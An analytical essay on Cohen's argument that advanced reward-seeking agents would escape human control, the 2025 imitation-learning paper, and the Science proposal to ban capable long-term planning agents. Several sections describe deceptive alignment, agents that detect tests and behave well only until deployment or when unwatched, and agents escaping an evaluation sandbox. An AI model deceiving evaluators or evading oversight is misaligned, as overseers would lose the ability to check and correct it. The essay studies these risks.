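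- **Software.** Referees in computer science seldom check code, though much of the research depends on it. Cohen answered that scientists take some things on trust without ceasing to care about the truth. This point hardly affects the 2022 paper, which makes a theoretical argument.
- **Resubmission.** Authors can send a rejected paper to another journal. If a flawed paper has a 30% chance at each, independently, it has a 76% chance of getting into one of the first four. Cohen replied that better venues mostly differ in how interesting a paper has to be, though he agreed that some lesser ones check validity badly. He considered it relevant that AAAI's reputation stands behind *AI Magazine*.

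By the end, the critic thought the disagreement was mainly about the difference between what peer review is supposed to do and what it actually does. The critic had reviewed papers without spending much time on the proofs, and saw the system mainly as a filter for blatantly bad work, but agreed that review at a good journal is worth much more than review at a bad one.

Cohen seems to be right about the aim of peer review, at least at this magazine, since Venable and Gundersen had promised a review for soundness, but the critic has the better case about its effect. In a 2008 study of reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, Sara Schroter and her colleagues inserted nine major errors into each of three manuscripts. On average, the reviewers found about three or fewer per manuscript.

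To estimate roughly what such a detection rate would imply, suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 50% chance that an argument has a serious gap. Suppose also that each referee has a 30% chance of noticing a gap, independently of the others, and that the editors reject the paper if any referee notices one. Otherwise, they are equally likely to accept a sound paper and one whose gap went unnoticed.

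| Number of referees | Chance that all of them miss a gap | Chance that a published argument has a gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 41% |
| 2 | 49% | 33% |
| 3 | 34% | 26% |

Acceptance would then be real evidence that the argument is valid, but far from proof. The numbers could be quite different for *AI Magazine*, because spotting a missing premise in a prose argument takes a different skill from spotting a flaw in a medical trial. Anyone who has worked through the derivation and found the missing premises has better evidence of whether it is valid than the referees' verdict.

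Other commenters valued the review for social reasons. One wrote that peer review means little on the forum but a lot elsewhere, and expected to cite the paper whenever someone wouldn't give them the benefit of the doubt. Cohen similarly wrote in a footnote that there is "enormous value" in having arguments examined by people with the power to reject them before others can respectably cite them without further defence.

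Another commenter noticed that the essay's original title could suggest that referees had reviewed the probabilities too. Cohen changed it to describe the estimate as "mostly based on" a peer-reviewed argument. The credences behind his 39% come from the essay, which *AI Magazine* didn't review.

### A reassuring paper in the same magazine

Cohen and Hutter, two of the three authors, later published the opposite conclusion about a different class of system. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (*AI Magazine*, 2025) argues that an advanced system trained to imitate humans would probably not cause human extinction.

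Cohen and Hutter give one short argument for this conclusion, rather than deriving it from a numbered list of assumptions, and then answer six opposing arguments. So the magazine published them on extinction without such a list, which might explain its decision in 2022. This fits the explanations based on standing and scope, but it is weak evidence. Referees may demand less from a paper with a reassuring conclusion, so we can't tell whether the 2022 paper would have been accepted without its list.

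Cohen and Hutter name the six arguments and trace each to a source:

| Argument | Source |
|---|---|
| Attention Director | Yudkowsky, 2008 |
| Cartesian Demon | Christiano, 2016 |
| Simplicity of Optimality | Krueger, 2019 |
| Character Destiny | Branwen, 2022 |
| Rational Subroutine | Yudkowsky, 2023 |
| Deceptive Alignment | Hubinger and colleagues, 2019 |

Christiano considers his argument only possibly correct for the systems people will end up building, and Branwen considers his scenario only plausible enough to discuss. Cohen and Hutter rewrote all six arguments because some of the originals are spread over many pages and have gaps. They say the originals are no stronger than the rewritten versions at the points they contest. They add that none of the six had been peer reviewed and that, as far as they know, only the last had even an informal review before publication.

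Most of the six involve a subroutine inside the imitator that takes over its behaviour to pursue its own goal. In deceptive alignment, for example, training produces a system with its own goal, and the system behaves as its trainers want until it can safely stop. Cohen and Hutter's first reply applies to all such cases. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and it would be a very basic mistake to think that one had. Very few people with that control would accept human extinction. A system that took over and then let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a human in both respects, and easy to tell apart from one. An advanced imitator will probably imitate well, so it probably won't do this.

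They conclude that anyone who claims otherwise should have to establish every step carefully, because training selects for behaviour indistinguishable from a human's.

This is a good reason to expect safe behaviour in situations like those in training. It does less to rule out a system that departs from human behaviour only rarely. Suppose a system does so in one situation in a billion, and training covers ten million situations drawn from the same mix. The chance that training includes at least one departure is about 1%. If people then use the system a billion times a day, they should expect about one departure every day. A takeover would look inhuman, but people might not notice until it had begun. The fact that a takeover would be bad imitation therefore doesn't rule out deceptive alignment. One also has to show that training is unlikely to produce the hidden goal, or that people would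 detect it in time.

The paper's introduction also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a commenter agreed with the paper's title but objected to its argument. The commenter argued that no human has ever taken over the world because none has ever been able to, so history is almost no evidence of what people would do with that ability. The commenter thought imitators would probably be safe because they would lack godlike powers, rather than because they would have humanlike motives.

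Someone else defended Cohen and Hutter, arguing that people benefit less from extra wealth as they get richer, so a person with $10 million has little reason to take big risks for $10 trillion. The defender also argued that people tend to gain power gradually, and that a good imitator would do the same. The commenter replied that people gain power gradually because they can't do it faster, and said they would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people wanted the $10 trillion without broad consent, if they could get and keep it.

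The objection seems right about the first half of Cohen and Hutter's argument if imitators can do things that no human could, such as running as many fast copies at once. It is weaker against the second half, because wanting power is different from accepting everyone's death. But that half depends on a judgement about human nature, not on the historical record. To use invented numbers, if one person in ten would seize control given the chance, and one in a hundred of those would then accept extinction, one person in a thousand has both dispositions. Among faithful imitators of a thousand people chosen at random, there is still a 63% chance that at least one has both, though the others might stop it.

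Cohen and Hutter want regulators to restrict long-term planning agents without burdening imitators. When they recommend this, they describe the 2022 paper as having identified "plausible conditions" under which a sufficiently competent planning agent would make extinction likely. This short summary is accurate and keeps the paper's claim conditional.

### How the headlines lost the condition

When the 2022 paper came out, Cohen wrote on Twitter that under "the conditions we have identified", an existential catastrophe "is not just possible, but likely". The Independent quoted this sentence, but its headline left out the conditions: *‘Existential catastrophe’ caused by AI is likely unavoidable, DeepMind researcher warns*.

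The headline also makes the claim stronger and broadens it from a particular kind of agent to AI in general. Cohen and his co-authors never claimed that catastrophe is unavoidable. They discussed designs that might avoid it, and The Independent itself quotes Cohen's advice to progress "slowly – if at all" towards more powerful AI, which would be pointless if catastrophe were unavoidable. Of the three authors, the article quotes only Cohen, who was at Oxford. Hutter was the DeepMind researcher.

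Motherboard, the technology section of Vice, ran a stronger headline, "Google Deepmind Researcher Co-Authors Paper Saying AI Will Eliminate Humanity", which omits the word "likely" as well as the conditions.

The Independent and Vice both correctly called *AI Magazine* peer-reviewed, but next to an unconditional claim, that description suggests that referees had approved a forecast. A referee could approve the paper's reasoning without believing its assumptions. This may have made the paper easier to accept, but it also makes the approval easy to misread when the assumptions are left out.

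DeepMind asked Motherboard to remove its mention of the company, according to Vice's *DeepMind Says It Had Nothing to Do With Research Paper*. A spokesperson said that DeepMind "was not involved in this work", that the paper listed Hutter's affiliation with the company in error, and that he had contributed only in his university role. The authors had asked for corrections, but the published paper still listed the affiliation when Vice reported this. DeepMind declined to say whether it agreed with the paper's conclusions.

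Cohen asked Motherboard for a similar correction. Motherboard's policy was to change a headline only if it contained a factual error, and a DeepMind researcher had in fact co-authored the paper. The headline was inaccurate about what the paper said, but Vice mentions no request to correct that.

Vice suggested that Google was distancing itself from unwelcome research, and compared the case to that of Timnit Gebru, whom Google fired in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the ethics of large machine learning models. The comparison is loose, since nothing in Vice's account suggests that DeepMind tried to stop the 2022 paper or punish Hutter. DeepMind does list the reassuring 2025 paper on its website, with *AI Magazine* as the venue. It may prefer that paper's conclusion, but the reason could equally be that the 2025 paper was part of someone's work for the company and the 2022 paper wasn't.

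## How the argument became a policy proposal in Science

The 2022 argument doesn't recommend a law. In the 2024 *Science* article, Cohen, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the legal scholars Noam Kolt and Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments forbid developers to build a class of agents above a certain level of capability, and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

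### What a Policy Forum is

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) publishes *Science*. *Engaging policy in science writing*, by Ruhl, Posner and Ricketts, quotes the journal's instructions to authors, which describe a Policy Forum as an analysis of what recent scientific results imply for policy, or a discussion of how science and society interact. Authors may give opinions, "but other views should be acknowledged".

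A Policy Forum in *Science* has 2,000 to 3,000 words, no more than 15 references and one or two figures, and draws on published work, according to *Science Formatting Requirements*, a guide from Manusights, a company that screens manuscripts before submission. *Science* has a separate format, the Policy Article, for new data and analyses. Cohen and his co-authors' article is three pages long.

Outside review of Policy Forums is optional. An older version of the journal's instructions classed them as commentary, which the editors could send to referees or not. Ruhl and colleagues, who studied all 220 Policy Forums from 2011 to 2015, write that outside reviewers see them "in many cases". The Hebrew University of Jerusalem's research database labels the article by Cohen and colleagues "peer-review". The label may be right, but it could also reflect the journal's general status. No account of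 how the editors handled this article appears to be public, so its publication in *Science* doesn't establish that referees checked the argument.

Publication doesn't mean that AAAS endorses the proposal. In a statement reproduced by the bookseller abe.pl, *Science* says that it presents "minority or conflicting points of view" and that its articles reflect their authors' views. The Associated Press, in a story carried by Fortune (2024), reported that leading AI scientists had "published research" in *Science*, a phrase that makes an argument for a law sound like a new finding.

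Arguing for a specific policy is normal in this format. Ruhl and colleagues found that about 60% of the 220 articles took a specific position, and that 27% also named who should act and what they should do.

### The argument in six premises

The proposed ban applies to long-term planning agents (LTPAs), which are algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer those they expect to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that long-horizon reinforcement learning agents are the central example in current research. But the definition allows any goal, including one that a programmer writes down directly.

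The case for the ban needs roughly these premises:

1. A reinforcement learning agent that plans far ahead, and from which people sometimes withhold reward, has a strong incentive to take humans out of the loop if it gets the opportunity.
2. LTPAs in general have an incentive to deceive humans and thwart their control.
3. A sufficiently capable LTPA could succeed.
4. Tests of such an agent are unlikely to reveal that it would try.
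5. Nobody currently has another way to make sure that it wouldn't.
6. The harm could be so grave and so hard to reverse that nobody should risk it without good evidence of safety.

The conclusion is that governments should not permit developers to build sufficiently capable LTPAs. The article's opening paragraph contains the claims about incentives and testing. Cohen stated the premise about current knowledge in the interview. The other two premises are implicit. "Sufficiently capable" has to mean capable of escaping control, and a ban makes sense only if the harm is bad enough to justify it.

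The condition about withholding reward in Premise 1 is easy to satisfy, because anyone who uses reward to train an agent has to withhold it sometimes. The example in *Science* is an agent trained to maximize profit on an online retail platform, with money as its reward. As long as the owner can stop the money, an agent that plans ahead may expect to earn more by making sure that nobody can. If the owner always paid the maximum, the agent would have no reason to do this, but it would also learn nothing about running a shop.

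An agent might not act on its incentives, which was the issue in the dispute over whether trained agents pursue reward. The LTPA definition avoids this dispute by covering only algorithms that prefer the plans they expect to serve their goal. An LTPA will therefore prefer to take control if it knows that doing so would best serve its goal. The same dispute still applies to the question of which real systems are LTPAs.

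Premise 2 needs a different justification from Premise 1, because an LTPA might have no reward to seize. The usual justification is instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to stop people from switching it off. But an agent whose goal included stopping whenever people asked would have much less reason to resist. Tarsney's theorems don't rule out such an agent, since they concern agents with random goals.

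Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that, in theory, there are LTPAs that would be "not only benign but magnificent", but that nobody has a solid understanding of what they are or how to make them. He added that going directly from the definition to the claim that bad things happen "would be invalid". The case for a ban therefore rests on nobody being able to tell which LTPAs are dangerous, rather than on all of them being dangerous.

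A text of 3,000 words with 15 references doesn't have room for most of the support for these premises, which has to come from other publications. The 2022 derivation alone depends on six listed assumptions and several unlisted ones. The opening paragraph of the *Science* article gives only three conditions for the incentive to arise: an advanced system has the objective of maximizing its reward, people withhold reward from it at some point, and it gets the opportunity to remove them.

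Shorter summaries of Cohen's work vary in how much of the condition they keep. LawZero, a research organization that Bengio founded, says on its *Michael Cohen* page that advanced long-term planners would probably interfere with certain observations and outcompete people for resources, "subject to several assumptions". The Future of Life Institute's *Michael Cohen* page uses the qualification "Without special design choices" and gives the outcome as the probable extinction of biological life. The second wording makes danger the default, which is a stronger claim than saying that danger follows from some assumptions.

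### Why passing a test proves little

Premise 4 rests on a dilemma. To find out whether an agent would escape human control, testers have to give it an opportunity. If the opportunity is real, the agent might take it, and the test could cause the catastrophe. If the opportunity is fake and the agent recognizes this, it has a good reason to behave well, because its developers will deploy it only if it passes.

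Testers could try to get around this problem by deceiving the agent. They could put it in a simulation, wait for it to do something that it thinks will free it, and shut it down. Cohen agreed that this should work on an agent that believes the simulation. But he worries that it will work for years, on one generation of agents after another, and then fail on the first agent that sees through it. Even hundreds of papers showing that the method was reliable would not apply to that agent.

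A test is weaker if an agent can recognize it. Suppose testers initially think there is a 50% chance that an agent would escape if it could. An agent that wouldn't escape always passes, and one that would escape fails unless it recognizes the test. If the chance of recognition is r, an agent that passes has an r / (1 + r) chance of being dangerous.

| Chance that a dangerous agent recognizes the test | Chance that an agent that passed is dangerous |
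|---|---|
| 1% | 1% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 100% | 50% |

In the last row, the testers learn nothing from the test. Repeating the test helps only if recognition depends partly on chance. If a dangerous agent had an independent 50% chance of recognizing each of ten tests, it would pass them all only about once in a thousand attempts. But an agent that understands how laboratories build simulations will probably recognize all ten.

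In this example only a dangerous agent can fail the test, so a failure shows that the agent is dangerous. Testing can therefore give regulators grounds to stop an agent, even if it can't justify approving one. Cohen goes too far when he says that research on such tests would be irrelevant to agents that can recognize them, because an agent that recognizes nine tests out of ten will still fail the tenth.

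But a dangerous agent might pass a test without recognizing that it is being tested. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) points out that an agent could behave well until a fixed date by which its developers will have deployed it. It could also behave well nearly all the time and misbehave only when its supervisors aren't paying attention. Osogami notes that people do something similar in job interviews and industrial product tests, and cites the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company's diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them.

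The two kinds of opportunity can also be hard to keep separate. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be in an isolated evaluation when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so the testers had unintentionally given them a real opportunity. The incident shows that a simulated opportunity is safe only if the agents can't get out of the simulation, though it doesn't show that those agents wanted to escape human control.

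The dilemma concerns tests of behaviour, so it doesn't rule out other evidence, such as a proof that a certain design has no reason to resist its operators, or a way of reading an agent's plans from its internal computations. The argument therefore also needs Premise 5.

### From "if" to a ban

Premise 5 is about the present. Cohen said that researchers don't know how to make an LTPA that could thwart human control but would decline to, and don't even have much of a roadmap. He wants governments to relax the rules once theory makes it possible to be confident that an LTPA is safe, so the proposed ban would last only until then. Developers would have a legal duty to show that an agent is safe before they build it, which is different from having the burden of proof in a debate.

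Cohen's own research makes this premise a little less secure. His pessimistic agent may be a counterexample because it can plan over a long horizon, though Cohen can still say that nobody has shown the design to work in a highly capable agent. But a ban on all long-term planners would probably cover it too, unless the law made an exception. His agent in a sealed room isn't a counterexample, even though he told the interviewer that people could build it, because its goals don't extend past the end of the episode and so it isn't a long-term planner.

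Premise 6 is a value judgement that no evidence about AI can establish. It treats the two possible mistakes differently. If governments ban an agent that would have been safe, people can build it later, but if they permit one that escapes, they may never get another chance to decide. Like the *Science* paper, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) questions whether people could correct the second mistake. It warns that emergency off-switches and rollbacks might not work for agents that operate in novel situations or take irreversible actions.

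To see how this judgement combines with the probabilities, let p be the chance of catastrophe without a ban, q the share of that risk that a ban would remove, L the loss if catastrophe happens, and D the cost of the ban, including the benefits people have to wait for. On a simple weighing of costs and benefits, the ban is worthwhile if

p × q × L > D

Suppose capable LTPAs would bring one unit of benefit a year, a ban would last ten years, and a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 units. Then D is 10 and L is 1,000.

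| Share of the risk that the ban removes | Chance of catastrophe at which the ban breaks even |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 20% | 5% |
| 1% | 100% |

The numbers are invented, but they show that the case for a ban doesn't depend on the 2022 paper's conclusion that catastrophe is "likely". Someone who thinks the probability is only 5% could still support an effective ban, while someone who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain without a ban could oppose one that removed less than 1% of the risk, perhaps because developers in other countries would go ahead anyway. The case for a ban does require a claim about whether the law would work, which the 2022 argument doesn't address.

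Some people would object to weighing extinction against convenience at all. They hold that nobody may impose a serious risk of death on everyone else without their consent, and that this principle justifies the ban without any estimate of D.

### How the ban would work

Because tests can't show whether an LTPA is safe, the proposed ban depends on the resources used to train a system rather than on test results. Under the *Science* article's rule, which Osogami quotes, a system counts as "dangerously capable" if its developers trained it "with enough resources to potentially exhibit those dangerous capabilities", and regulators should not permit dangerously capable LTPAs.

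Cohen described to the Center for AI Policy how regulators could apply his and his colleagues' proposal. They would write the LTPA definition into law and list the capabilities that would let an agent escape control and take over infrastructure. They would then estimate what resources and kind of training could produce those capabilities, and forbid LTPAs that use that many resources. The proposal also includes mandatory reporting and controls on production, so that nobody could easily build such an agent in secret.

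The most practical measure of resources is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system, though Cohen called it crude. He suggested that regulators might be confident about systems below "10 to the 20 something" operations, or maybe "10 to the 30 something", depending on what the next few years showed. He would exempt systems that purely imitate humans, however much compute they took. For other countries, he suggested treaties with verification or restrictions on their access to the hardware.

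He thought smaller steps could help in the meantime, such as export controls on hardware and more openness about companies' safety tests. He also said the idea might need more careful academic consideration before lawmakers pass any law that could be sufficient.

### Does the category fit the danger?

The definition of an LTPA is broad enough to include a program that plans a shipping company's routes for the next ten years, which nobody thinks is dangerous. The capability threshold is supposed to exempt such a program, but it can't separate harmless agents from dangerous ones if both are highly capable. Cohen admits that the ban would stop some agents that would have been safe. He said research could reduce the number of these mistakes, but he doubts that anyone will find a very precise boundary, and he thinks it is too risky to wait for one.

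That reply is reasonable if the dangerous agents may be built before the research is finished. If they are decades away, governments have time to develop a better definition, and the argument for acting on the present one is much weaker.

The definition may also be too narrow, because it covers algorithms *designed* to prefer plans that serve a long-term goal. Cohen describes today's chatbots as "a bit of a kind of unholy hybrid" of imitation and reinforcement learning, and thinks most of their strength comes from the imitation. If such a system came to pursue an unintended long-term goal, its developers could argue that they hadn't designed it to. Legislators would have to decide whether the category depends on the designers' aim, the training method or the system's behaviour. Relying on behaviour would bring back the testing problem, because an agent could hide its long-term plans.

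*Existential risks from AI?* (2024), a blog post published eleven days after the article, argues that the article misdescribes reinforcement learning, on much the same grounds as Turner's objection to the 2022 paper. It adds that an engineer could build a machine that sought reinforcement for its own sake, but that the machine wouldn't do its task any better and might do it worse, because it would look for reward elsewhere.

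The results on o3 also bear on this objection, which is stronger against the claim that the ban is urgently needed than against the ban itself. A machine that only repeats reinforced responses isn't a long-term planning agent (LTPA), so the ban wouldn't apply to it. If the post is right, developers would have little reason to build the forbidden agents, and the ban would do little harm.

The post also suggests that engineers who did give an AI self-interest could give it morality as well, with a fixed balance between its own interests and other people's. Cohen can agree that such an agent would be safe if it worked as intended. But it would have to learn how other people were doing from its observations, and an agent that cares about what its observations show could face the same choice as in the 2022 argument, between acting on the world and acting on the camera.

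### Lost benefits

The ban would prevent people from using very capable agents for long projects, where such agents would be most valuable. Bengio and colleagues note that much research already aims to lengthen the planning horizon of the most advanced systems. This worries them because a plan to take control of humanity would probably be complex and take a long time, so an AI that can't plan far ahead is much less likely to carry one out.

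Their alternative is a capable AI that isn't an agent. It could produce synthetic training data for narrow systems, each expert in one field, so people could get some of the benefits without a general long-term planner. But they warn that narrow systems that are themselves agents could combine their skills and collude. They consider a strictly non-agentic system the safest.

This answers only part of the objection, because a system that advises on how to run a company isn't a full substitute for one that runs it. Letting agents act under close supervision is less restrictive but has a similar drawback. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that supervision can be expensive and can undermine the autonomy that makes agents worth using.

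### Measuring capability by compute

Osogami accepts the danger but thinks that training compute is a poor measure of it. It works fairly well for ordinary language models because they share an architecture and mainly differ in size and amount of training data. A common estimate of their training compute is

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. For Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives about 4 × 10²⁵ operations.

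An agent can also become more capable by computing for longer after training, for example by searching through thousands of possible plans before it acts. Two developers could start with the same model, and one could make it a much better planner without using more training compute. A ban based only on training compute would treat the two systems alike.

Counting the later computation as well is difficult. Osogami points out that the results of one search can be stored and used in another, and that many copies of an agent can work on the same problem without knowing about one another. An agent can also search for a good plan, then train itself to produce that plan without searching again.

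Any fixed threshold also becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, it would fall by a factor of about 1,000 in ten years. A limit of 10²⁸ operations would then have to fall to about 10²⁵ to stop the same agents. Regulators could lower the limit, but if they did so too late, the dangerous agent could already exist.

Cohen and his co-authors can reply that a crude limit is better than none while tests are unreliable. Osogami would also keep compute limits, as one part of a larger set of rules. The criticism is therefore an objection to relying on compute alone, and it is compatible with a ban.

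### Limiting how long agents act alone

Osogami proposes that regulators also limit how many actions an agent may take before a human has to step in. The developer would first remove every action that is dangerous by itself, such as launching a nuclear weapon. A few of the remaining actions together would probably do little harm, but nobody can be confident that a sequence of thousands or millions is safe when an agent has optimized it.

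In the simplest version, regulators would allow T consecutive actions once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk. Developers would have to submit a list of permitted actions, the proposed limit and the evidence for it. An agent that reached the limit before finishing could consult a human and continue under supervision.

This rule would apply to an agent regardless of how much compute went into it or whether anyone had designed it as a long-term planner. It would also limit the damage an agent could do between checks. But the evidence it requires would be hard to get. With 100 permitted actions, there are 10²⁰ different sequences of ten, so regulators could examine only a tiny sample. A record of safe short sequences would also be weak evidence about an agent that was waiting for the limit to rise, which is a version of Osogami's example of an agent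 that waits for a date.

Osogami calls the proposal a baseline for further research. He suggests that agents could count their own actions and stop at the limit, but says that how to ensure they stop is an open question. He also has no solution for agents that complete one another's work without coordinating.

Osogami's account of the *Science* article omits two qualifications. He writes that Cohen and his co-authors compellingly argue that long-term planning agents (LTPAs) "should never be developed". They wanted to ban only sufficiently capable LTPAs, though this difference is mostly one of wording, since Osogami describes LTPAs as planning far more effectively than humans. The word "never" does change the proposal, because Cohen would lift the ban when researchers learn how to make LTPAs safe.

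### Whether any law uses the category

Cohen continued to present the proposal after it appeared, including at an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative seminar in December 2024. The article has 32 citations in the Hebrew University's database. Ruhl and colleagues report that Policy Forums from 2011 to 2015 with fully specified proposals averaged over 100 citations, though those articles had more time to accumulate them.

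No law appears to have adopted the LTPA category. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, whether or not it plans for the long term. Llama 3.1 exceeds that threshold by the estimate above. The Act imposes duties on providers of such models, such as supplying technical documentation, rather than banning the models. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 also relied on training compute, but President Trump later revoked it.

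California's bill SB 1047 addressed AI that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Cohen defended the bill in September 2024, while it awaited the governor's decision, but said it was hardly about loss of control. The governor vetoed it later that month.

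## Who has to argue next once the assumptions are stated

In his essay, Cohen argues that a very capable agent must be trying to get reward, and writes that "a seriously strong argument should be demanded" before readers give up this claim. Whether critics must provide such an argument depends on who has the burden of argument, the obligation at a given point in a dispute to give reasons or concede. Walton (1988), in the journal *Argumentation*, asked how such a burden is set at the start of a reasoned dialogue and how it constrains later moves.

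Legal theorists have worked out in detail who has to argue next. Prakken and Sartor's *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof* discusses three burdens, which a murder trial can illustrate. The prosecution has the burden of persuasion, so it loses if the jurors still doubt the defendant's guilt at the end of the trial. A defendant who claims self-defence usually has a burden of production, because the court won't consider the claim until there is some evidence for it. The tactical burden lies with whichever side would lose if no more evidence were presented. It can shift between the sides many times, while the burden of persuasion stays with the side the law assigned it to.

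The dispute about AI involves three duties that are easy to confuse. Anyone who asserts something has a duty to support it, much like the burden of persuasion. Anyone who rejects the conclusion of an existing argument has a duty to answer that argument, which is closer to the tactical burden. The third is a legal duty, proposed by Cohen and his co-authors in *Science*, to show that an agent is safe before building it. This duty would exist only if a legislature created it, regardless of who was winning the debate.

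The American jurist John Henry Wigmore described the burden of proof as the risk of nonpersuasion. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) discusses his example, in which A wants M to do something and risks "M's nonaction because of doubt". Cohen is currently in A's position. If governments are in doubt, they do nothing and developers carry on. Under the proposed legal duty, the same doubt would stop the developer.

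### The case for a shift

A critic who accepts that the 2022 argument is valid but calls catastrophe very unlikely must doubt that all six assumptions hold, perhaps without realizing it. It is fair to ask which assumptions the critic doubts, and the list makes that question easier to answer. If Cohen had only described a frightening future, a critic could have called it speculative, and neither would have known what to discuss next.

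This applies only to a critic who accepts the derivation, since a critic can also answer by disputing a step. Mothilal and colleagues point out that an analyst can find an argument needs an assumption its author never explicitly used. A critic who notices that the six assumptions don't mention energy has done this, and Cohen then has to argue next.

Cohen makes a bolder claim about Assumption 4, which requires an experiment that the agent can run with little sacrifice. He says that denying any such experiment is possible, even for an extremely advanced agent, "carries a burden of proof". He is right, since the denial covers every experiment the agent could think of. But it doesn't follow that people should assume such an experiment exists until someone shows otherwise, because a critic who takes no position on whether one exists has nothing to prove.

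High stakes might also shift the burden. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the worse a possible failure would be, the less probable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Courts put the heavier burden on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is so bad, while emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack. Price concludes that the bar for setting aside concerns about existential risk from AI is "exceedingly high". He criticizes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* for dismissing such concerns as fearmongering without anything like the expertise he thinks that would require.

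Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The night before the 1986 launch, engineers at the company that supplied the booster rockets warned that cold could make their seals fail. The engineers' managers first recommended a delay, then overruled them under pressure from NASA. In effect, the engineers had to show that the launch was dangerous, when NASA should have had to show that it was safe. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. For AI, Price suggests commercial aviation as a very crude guide, which has about one serious accident per 10 million flights.

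Price's principle is about what people should do, and it does not make catastrophe more probable. A critic can put the risk at 1% without having to prove that figure. But someone who says governments can ignore the risk needs a much lower figure, and good reasons for it.

Price also considers the Pascal's mugging objection, that anyone could stop almost anything by claiming it might cause an enormous disaster. He replies that people have to rely on the expertise of those who raise the alarm, and that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. This reply limits how far the principle can support a purely conditional argument, which yields no probability of catastrophe until somebody assigns one to its assumptions.

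### The case against a shift

A critic can decline to believe the conclusion without believing it is false. Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The burden of proof and its role in argumentation*, contrast courts with critical discussion. A court has to reach a decision, so it needs a rule for cases where doubt remains. In a discussion, people often only want to make a claim more or less believable, and it may not matter whether belief passes any particular threshold. A reader can finish the 2022 paper somewhat more worried than before without having to accept or reject its conclusion.

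An author who only supposes that his assumptions are true can't ask a critic to refute them. Once he claims that they are probably true, as Cohen does in his essay, he has a duty to support them. He can't ask critics to reply as though he had asserted the assumptions, then say when challenged that he was only supposing them.

A reader asked which assumption they reject can honestly answer "none". They can find each assumption more likely than not and still think it very unlikely that they all hold, just as a publisher can be nearly certain that a long book contains a misprint without being able to say on which page. The table shows how probable each assumption would be if they were independent and equally doubtful.

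| Chance that all six hold | Chance of each one |
|---|---|
| 50% | 89% |
| 5% | 61% |
| 1% | 46% |
| 1 in 10 million | 7% |

Slight doubt about each assumption is therefore enough to conclude that the argument probably fails. To meet Price's aviation standard, however, a critic would have to be about 93% confident that each assumption is false. A critic with milder doubts would have to argue that the assumptions fail in different cases and that these cases together cover almost every possibility. Either way, the critic would still have to rule out other routes to catastrophe.

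Vague terms also make assumptions hard to challenge. If a critic builds an agent that never tests where its reward comes from, Cohen can answer that it wasn't "sufficiently advanced". When no possible result would count against an assumption, the critic can reasonably ask what it means, and the author has to argue next, or at least explain. Cohen partly does this in the essay, where he defines "sufficiently advanced" and gives percentages that a critic can dispute. "Large inductive bias" and "rich enough action space" still have no such definition.

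### Assumption 5 as a rule about who must argue

Assumption 5 differs from the other five because it makes the absence of an argument a reason for belief. Under this assumption, an achievement is probably possible for an agent with a wide enough range of actions if nobody could conceivably find a theoretical argument that rules it out. A critic who accepts this also accepts that lacking such an argument counts against them.

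Logicians call this kind of reasoning an argument from ignorance. Textbooks have treated it as a fallacy since John Locke, but Bayindir and her co-authors note that scientists routinely draw conclusions from negative evidence. In *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, Oaksford and Hahn (2004) argue that some of these arguments are legitimate and that the textbook examples are merely weak.

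Probability theory can show which kind Assumption 5 is. Let p be the probability that an achievement is possible before anyone looks for an argument against it. Let d be the probability that, if it were impossible, people could find a theoretical argument showing this. Nobody can find a sound argument against something that is possible, so if no argument can be found, the probability that the achievement is possible becomes

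p / (p + (1 − p) × (1 − d))

If p starts at 50%:

| Chance of finding an argument if the achievement were impossible (d) | Chance that it is possible, given that there is no argument |
|---|---|
| 99% | 99% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 0% | 50% |

The rule seems reasonable for landing people on Mars. Physicists understand energy and motion well enough to have shown that perpetual motion machines can't work. If a law of physics ruled out a crewed landing, they could very probably show that too. The lack of any such demonstration is good evidence that a space programme with enough money and time could land people there.

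Now suppose the achievement is to make one particular judge resign within an hour by sending her text messages. The agent can send any text it likes, so its range of actions is wide, and no psychological theory could prove that every possible sequence of messages would fail. Assumption 5 therefore implies that the agent can probably succeed. But psychologists would be just as unable to prove impossibility if no messages could make the judge resign. So d is close to zero, and the lack of an argument for impossibility is almost no evidence that the agent can succeed. Someone who initially put the chance of success at 1% should still put it at about 1%.

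Taking over the world is partly an engineering problem, but much of it depends on how governments, companies and individuals respond, and no theory of their responses is precise enough to prove that a takeover would fail. The lack of a proof is therefore weak evidence that one could succeed. The rule is more informative about Cohen's sealed room, because engineers could examine a small, closed system and, if it were secure, might well be able to prove it. But the derivation applies the rule to an agent acting freely in the world, where the rule is least informative.

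The rule also applies to people. Humanity has a very wide range of actions, and nobody has a theoretical argument that it could never keep an advanced agent under control. If nobody could conceivably find one, Assumption 5 implies that it is probably possible for humanity to keep control too. The two results are compatible if the outcome depends on who plays better, but then the argument relies on Assumption 6 to determine who wins.

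Another difficulty is that applying Assumption 5 requires claiming that nobody could *conceivably* find an argument against a takeover, which is much stronger than saying that nobody has found one. By Cohen's own standard, this carries a burden of proof, because it is a claim that something doesn't exist anywhere in a vast space. He applies that standard to critics who claim that no cheap experiments exist.

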